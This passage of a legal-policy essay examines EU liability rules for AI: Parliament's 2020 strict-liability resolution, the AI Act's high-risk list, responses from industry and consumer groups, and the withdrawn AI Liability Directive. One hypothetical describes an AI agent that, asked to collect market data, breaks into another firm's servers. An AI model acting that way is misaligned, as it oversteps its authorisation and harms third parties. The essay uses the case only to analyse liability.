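Many countries already hold car owners strictly liable, so victims might not have had to rely on presumed fault even if robotaxis were left off the list. Recital 17 preserves stricter national laws for unlisted systems. However, Article 4(5) gives the regulation priority where it and national law classify AI systems differently for strict liability, and a robotaxi company could have used this to argue that the national rule no longer applied.

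An autonomous surgical robot can do just as much harm to an individual, but recital 13 uses surgery as its example of what is not random, since the patient is known and has usually consented. This is the least convincing part of the definition, because a patient who agrees to an operation doesn't agree to a software failure, and someone under anaesthetic is less able than a pedestrian to find out what went wrong. Voss's own list did not follow the distinction consistently, as a care robot might have counted as an "autonomous robot" in assistance even if it helped only one person at home.

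A hiring tool is harder to classify. The employer doesn't know in advance who will apply, and under the adopted recital, effects on fundamental rights count towards severity. But a rejected applicant has no physical injury, so she would need to show significant immaterial harm and a verifiable economic loss, such as the salary she would have earned. Voss's draft excluded immaterial harm, so a hiring tool could hardly have qualified as high-risk under it.

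An AI agent carries out long tasks on a computer by itself. A company might ask one to collect market data, and the agent might break into another firm's servers to get it. That firm is a third party that never consented, the agent chose the method, and few people would expect a request for market data to lead to a break-in. The regulation also explicitly covers "virtual" activities. On these points the agent fits Article 3(c) at least as well as the robotaxi does, though the firm would still have to show damage to property or another kind of harm that the regulation recognises.

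None of Voss's five entries would have covered the agent, and writing one that would is difficult. A street-cleaning machine does one job in one sector, but the same agent can book flights and edit a hospital's records. Listing it for every sector would make an operator strictly liable for trivial uses, while listing it for only a few would leave the break-in uncovered.

### The AI Act's different list

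The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, also has a category of high-risk systems, but it uses the category to impose duties before anyone is harmed. Developers of these systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The Act aims to protect safety and fundamental rights, but it gives an injured person no right to compensation.

As adopted, the AI Act treats AI for recruitment, exam marking and credit scoring as high-risk. A surgical robot normally qualifies too, as a medical device that needs outside approval. The Act leaves drones and road vehicles largely to separate EU rules on aviation and vehicle approval. This nearly reverses Voss's approach to hiring tools, surgical robots and robotaxis. He was looking for machines that injure strangers who have nobody to claim against, but a job applicant or a patient can need protection from a system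 even when the operator knows who they are. Copying the AI Act's list into a liability law would make employers strictly liable for their hiring software and leave out most drones and driverless cars.

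## How industry, consumer groups and the Commission responded

Between Voss's draft and the vote, two trade associations argued against strict liability for AI operators in papers that do not mention the draft. BEUC and BusinessEurope, the main consumer and business federations, set out their positions later, in reply to the Commission, so their comments cover much more than the resolution.

### Industry before the vote

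Bitkom, a German association representing more than 2,700 digital companies, published its position paper, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, in June 2020. It opposed both strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk systems. It argued that traffic and air safety rules already covered the risks of autonomous vehicles, drones and cleaning machines, all of which were on Voss's list.

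This is more convincing for cars than for cleaning machines, because many countries already hold car owners strictly liable. Safety rules are meant to prevent accidents and don't necessarily determine who pays after one. Someone knocked over by a cleaning machine in a railway station might have only ordinary fault law to rely on.

Bitkom also thought that liability law should treat all technologies alike, especially since AI can prevent human errors. Suppose a company's manually driven cleaning machines injure ten people a year, and the company is at fault in four cases. Autonomous machines would injure six. If the company keeps its drivers, it compensates four people under ordinary fault law, but if it switches to the safer machines, it must compensate all six under strict liability for AI. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) later acknowledged that strict liability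 could discourage businesses from choosing AI over an equivalent technology, although the Commission expected the benefits of clearer, uniform rules to offset this.

Bitkom also worried that a "dynamic" definition of high risk could expose companies to much stricter liability at short notice. The adopted text partly addresses this, because its list of high-risk systems is exhaustive and new entries take effect only after six months. But the retroactive rule for repeated incidents would still have exposed companies to stricter liability at short notice.

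Insurance Europe, the federation of European insurers, objected in August 2020. In *The European insurance industry's views on artificial intelligence*, it argued that strict liability with compulsory insurance "would not work" because the risks were too varied and insurers had too little data about them. The federation also saw no need for a compensation fund, and Voss agreed on that point.

Parliament conceded the lack of data but kept the duty to insure. The objection that the risks were too dissimilar depends on how broad the entries in the list of high-risk systems are. AI systems in general have little in common, but delivery drones are fairly similar to one another, so narrow entries would have made the risks easier to insure. Because the list was empty, insurers couldn't tell which risks they were supposed to cover.

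Insurers opposed the law even though it would force companies to buy their products. One likely reason is that compulsory cover restricts insurers' freedom to exclude risks or limit what they pay. The European Commission expected these restrictions to push up premiums.

In February 2021, after the vote, the federation added that changing the burden of proof could also make AI harder to insure. It wanted legislators to wait until the risks were better understood (Insurance Europe, *New paper outlines European insurance industry positions on liability and artificial intelligence*, 2021). It also maintained that existing law worked well for AI, but insurers had few AI claims from which to judge, which weakens that statement too.

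### The replies to the Commission

BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, replied to the Commission's consultation on liability in January 2022. BEUC's *Adapting Civil Liability Rules to the New Digital Technologies* (2022) cites the resolution when discussing the term "operator". BEUC feared that consumers might count as operators because they benefit from using AI, and wanted to restrict the term to professionals. The criticism is justified, since Article 3 can be read to include consumers.

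BEUC also rejected different liability rules for different levels of risk because the harm has already happened by the time the victim sues, which was much the same reason Gebhardt gave. Yet it was open to compulsory insurance, which it accepted would require a list of products. These positions are compatible because a list could determine which operators must insure without determining what their victims have to prove. Parliament used one list for both purposes, so a victim's rights depended on a classification that was partly about insurance.

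BEUC wanted the professional to bear the burden of proof in every case involving machine learning or automated decisions. It doubted that disclosure of technical data would help consumers who can't interpret it. Article 8 of Parliament's proposal shifts only part of the burden, because it presumes fault but leaves the victim to prove causation. BEUC also wanted compensation for immaterial harm and lost data, whereas Parliament covered immaterial harm only if it led to a verifiable economic loss.

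In *Adapting liability rules to the digital age and artificial intelligence* (2022), BusinessEurope, whose members are 40 national business federations, asked for solid evidence before any new AI liability rules were introduced, and wanted such rules only for specific high-risk uses. A year later, it cited Parliament's view that liability law needed no complete revision. It argued that even the specific adjustments Parliament wanted had to be proven necessary, and that AI should stay under fault-based liability.

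BusinessEurope's *Product Liability and AI Liability Directives* (2023) objected that the rules on proof in the Commission's own later proposals made defendants "guilty until proven innocent". The phrase fits Article 8 of Parliament's proposal better, because that article does presume fault. But a few EU countries already presumed fault in their general liability law, so Parliament's idea was not especially radical.

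The two federations drew on the same 2018 Commission evaluation of product liability. BEUC cited its finding that 53% of rejected claims failed because victims couldn't prove a defect and its link to the damage. BusinessEurope replied that the parties settled 60–70% of cases and that problems of proof arose mainly with medicines and medical products. The settlement figure is weak evidence that proof isn't a problem, because a victim who expects to lose in court may accept a small settlement. On the other hand, a high share of failures in pharmaceutical cases is little evidence about claims involving robots.

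Injury lawyers were more favourable to Parliament's approach. PEOPIL (2024), a European association of such lawyers, recorded a positive view of strict liability for operators of high-risk systems. Orgalim, which represents technology manufacturers, commented on the Commission's later proposal for an AI liability directive (Livraghi, 2023). It is unclear whether Orgalim or DigitalEurope, a federation of digital companies, took a position on the 2020 resolution.

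The Commission held a series of webinars in June 2020 that covered the limits on compensation. Consumer representatives opposed any limits, while others thought insurers couldn't calculate their exposure without them. Carmakers doubted that the EU should set the limits, because countries calculate damages differently. This is a reasonable objection to Parliament's €2 million maximum, which would have reduced compensation more for victims in countries with generous awards.

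The consultation that BEUC and BusinessEurope answered also asked about strict liability for AI that poses serious risks of injury to the public. The European Commission distinguished between a uniform rule and a minimum rule that countries could make stricter:

| Respondents | Uniform rule | Minimum rule |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 68 of 88 in favour | 47 of 88 in favour |
| Businesses | 28 in favour, 35 against | 12 in favour, 59 against |
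| Consumer organisations | None in favour, 6 against | 4 in favour, 3 against |

These are small, self-selected groups, so the figures are weak evidence of opinion in general. They do suggest that many businesses objected less to strict liability than to 27 versions of it. Parliament's regime for listed systems took priority over conflicting national classifications, so it was closer to the uniform rule, which no consumer organisation supported.

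### Criticism from legal scholars

Galbois-Lehalle welcomed the resolution but thought it favoured investment over the protection of citizens. One criticism was that victims could use the data from an AI system but would usually need an expert to analyse it. This criticism is valid for proving causation but matters less for fault, which the victim never has to prove.

Another criticism was that the limits on compensation could make a listed system less risky for its operator than an unlisted one. This is possible only for losses above €2 million. Suppose a victim has losses of €5 million in a country that doesn't limit compensation. The operator of a listed system pays €2 million, the limit, whether or not it was careful. The operator of an unlisted system pays the full €5 million, but only if it fails to prove due care, so on average it pays more only if it fails in over 40% of such cases.

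Galbois-Lehalle also contrasted the limits with product liability law, which supposedly had none. The 1985 directive did allow countries to cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical defective items, but at no less than about €70 million. Parliament's figures still look low by comparison.

Antunes's *Civil Liability Applicable to Artificial Intelligence* (2020) examined whether the division into strict liability and presumed fault was consistent with the assumptions behind the resolution. Parliament acted mainly because of opacity, which is presumably as much of a problem with a loan-scoring program as with a drone. Presuming fault helps the victim in both cases, and the danger to bystanders can justify strict liability for the drone. The division is therefore consistent on fault, though neither regime does much about causation.

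### The Commission's 2022 proposal

On 28 September 2022 the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive. It kept fault-based liability but was meant to make fault and causation easier to prove. Under the proposal, courts could order companies to disclose evidence about systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. If a company refused, the court would presume that it had breached its duty of care. Once the victim had established a breach, the court could also presume, under certain conditions, that the breach had influenced what the AI system did.

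Suppose a delivery robot runs into a pedestrian after its operator neglected a required software update. Under Parliament's Article 8, the pedestrian proves that the robot injured him, and the operator has to prove due care, which it cannot do. Under the Commission's proposal, the pedestrian has to prove both the injury and the neglected update. The court can then presume that the missing update affected the robot's behaviour.

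The two rules differ most when nobody can establish whether the operator was careful. Parliament's rule would have made the operator pay, while the Commission's would have left the pedestrian uncompensated unless a refusal to disclose evidence led the court to presume a breach.

In other respects the Commission's proposal was broader. It applied to claims against anyone at fault, including a developer who didn't count as an operator, and it let national law decide which types of harm were covered. A job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool could have claimed for distress where national law allowed it. Parliament had asked for a regulation, but the Commission chose a directive because it expected governments to resist a regulation that didn't fit their civil law.

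### Why strict liability had to wait

The Commission compared three options. The first was to ease the burden of proof. The second was to ease it and add strict liability, possibly with compulsory insurance. The third, which the Commission chose, was to ease the burden of proof first and later review whether strict liability and compulsory insurance were needed. The review would have come five years after the deadline for countries to adopt the new rules.

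Cost does not seem to have been the main obstacle. The European Commission estimated that easing the burden of proof would raise liability insurance premiums across the EU by €5.35–16.1 million a year. Adding strict liability and compulsory insurance would bring the increase to €12.44–37.57 million a year, a difference of only about €21 million even at the upper estimates.

An economic study commissioned for the assessment had favoured strict liability. It considered four options and found two most suitable, both of which combined strict liability with compulsory insurance for operators of AI with a specific risk profile. One of these was a regulation that also reversed the burden of proof for other AI, which is very close to what Parliament had requested. However, few companies answered the study's surveys and many thought it was too early to judge, so its conclusions relied heavily on economic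 theory.

The Commission gave two main reasons for waiting. It didn't know whether a gap would remain once victims had an easier burden of proof, and it didn't yet know enough about the systems that might need strict liability or how companies would use them. The second reason is essentially the problem of the empty annex, since Parliament had left the list of such systems to the Commission, which also postponed it.

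There were also no court cases showing the problem, and BusinessEurope later cited their absence against the proposal. The Commission attributed it to most of the relevant systems not yet being on the market. That made waiting reasonable in 2022, but court cases are an unreliable guide to the size of the gap. Victims who can't identify a defendant or expect to lose often won't sue, and the Commission acknowledged that its estimates of litigation costs left them out. It also acknowledged that any gap would continue to cause disadvantages until the review was complete.

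### The new Product Liability Directive

On the same day in 2022, the Commission proposed a replacement for the Product Liability Directive, and this one became law in 2024. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It applies to products placed on the market after that date, so the 1985 rules will still cover older products.

The new directive counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. BusinessEurope had wanted to include only software embedded in physical products. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects that arise after the sale through updates under their control. This achieves much of what Parliament wanted when it asked that backend operators count as producers.

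Under the new directive, the victim still has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them. But courts can order disclosure of evidence, and they can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. BEUC had wanted a full reversal of the burden of proof. It was more successful on the €500 threshold for property damage, which the directive abolishes.

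The directive doesn't make a delivery company liable just because it operates a robot that somebody else made. If the robot injures a pedestrian but wasn't defective and nobody was at fault, the pedestrian still depends on whatever strict liability rules the country has. Voss had wanted strict liability for this case in 2020.

### Voss and the withdrawn proposal

Voss became Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Liability Directive (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2023). The proposed directive omitted the central element of his 2020 proposal.

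In September 2024 the research service published a study that recommended widening the directive's scope, according to Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*. The study also reopened the question of strict liability, which the Commission had meant to leave until its review.

Members disagreed over whether to have the directive at all. Złotowski, who in 2020 had wanted the high-risk list reviewed every three months, was now drafting the internal market committee's opinion and rejected the whole proposal. The committee held a lively first debate on 28 January 2025, while still waiting for the Legal Affairs Committee's report, according to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*.

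Two weeks later, the Commission announced in its work programme that it intended to withdraw the proposal. It saw "no foreseeable agreement" and said it would assess whether to make another proposal or take a different approach. Parliament had not yet adopted a position, so the Commission was predicting how negotiations would go, but the division in the internal market committee made its prediction plausible. Złotowski welcomed the announcement, as Agence Europe's *In European Parliament, right and left at loggerheads* reports, while Voss opposed it. The committee continued to examine the proposal for a time, according to Agence Europe's *In European Parliament, directive on artificial intelligence liability given fragile reprieve*, but the Commission later withdrew it.

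### The 2025 study

In July 2025 Parliament published a new study by Bertolini, again requested by the Legal Affairs Committee. Bertolini found both the new Product Liability Directive and the withdrawn proposal inadequate for high-risk AI, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*. He recommended a separate strict liability regime, partly to prevent EU countries from developing different rules.

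The study revives the main idea of the 2020 resolution but uses the AI Act's concept of high risk, so legislators wouldn't have to list high-risk systems from scratch. But that concept fits hiring tools better than the machines Voss had in mind.

The other change would make a single operator liable, where Parliament had made all operators jointly liable. The victim would not have to work out which of several companies controlled the system, and one insurer could cover the whole risk. Companies could still divide the cost among themselves by contract. But if the liable operator is bankrupt, the victim has nobody else to claim against under the regime. Joint liability protects the victim against this, but leads to disputes between operators over their shares. A single liable operator is therefore the better design only if the duty to insure works, and Parliament's 2020 draft did little to ensure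 that.
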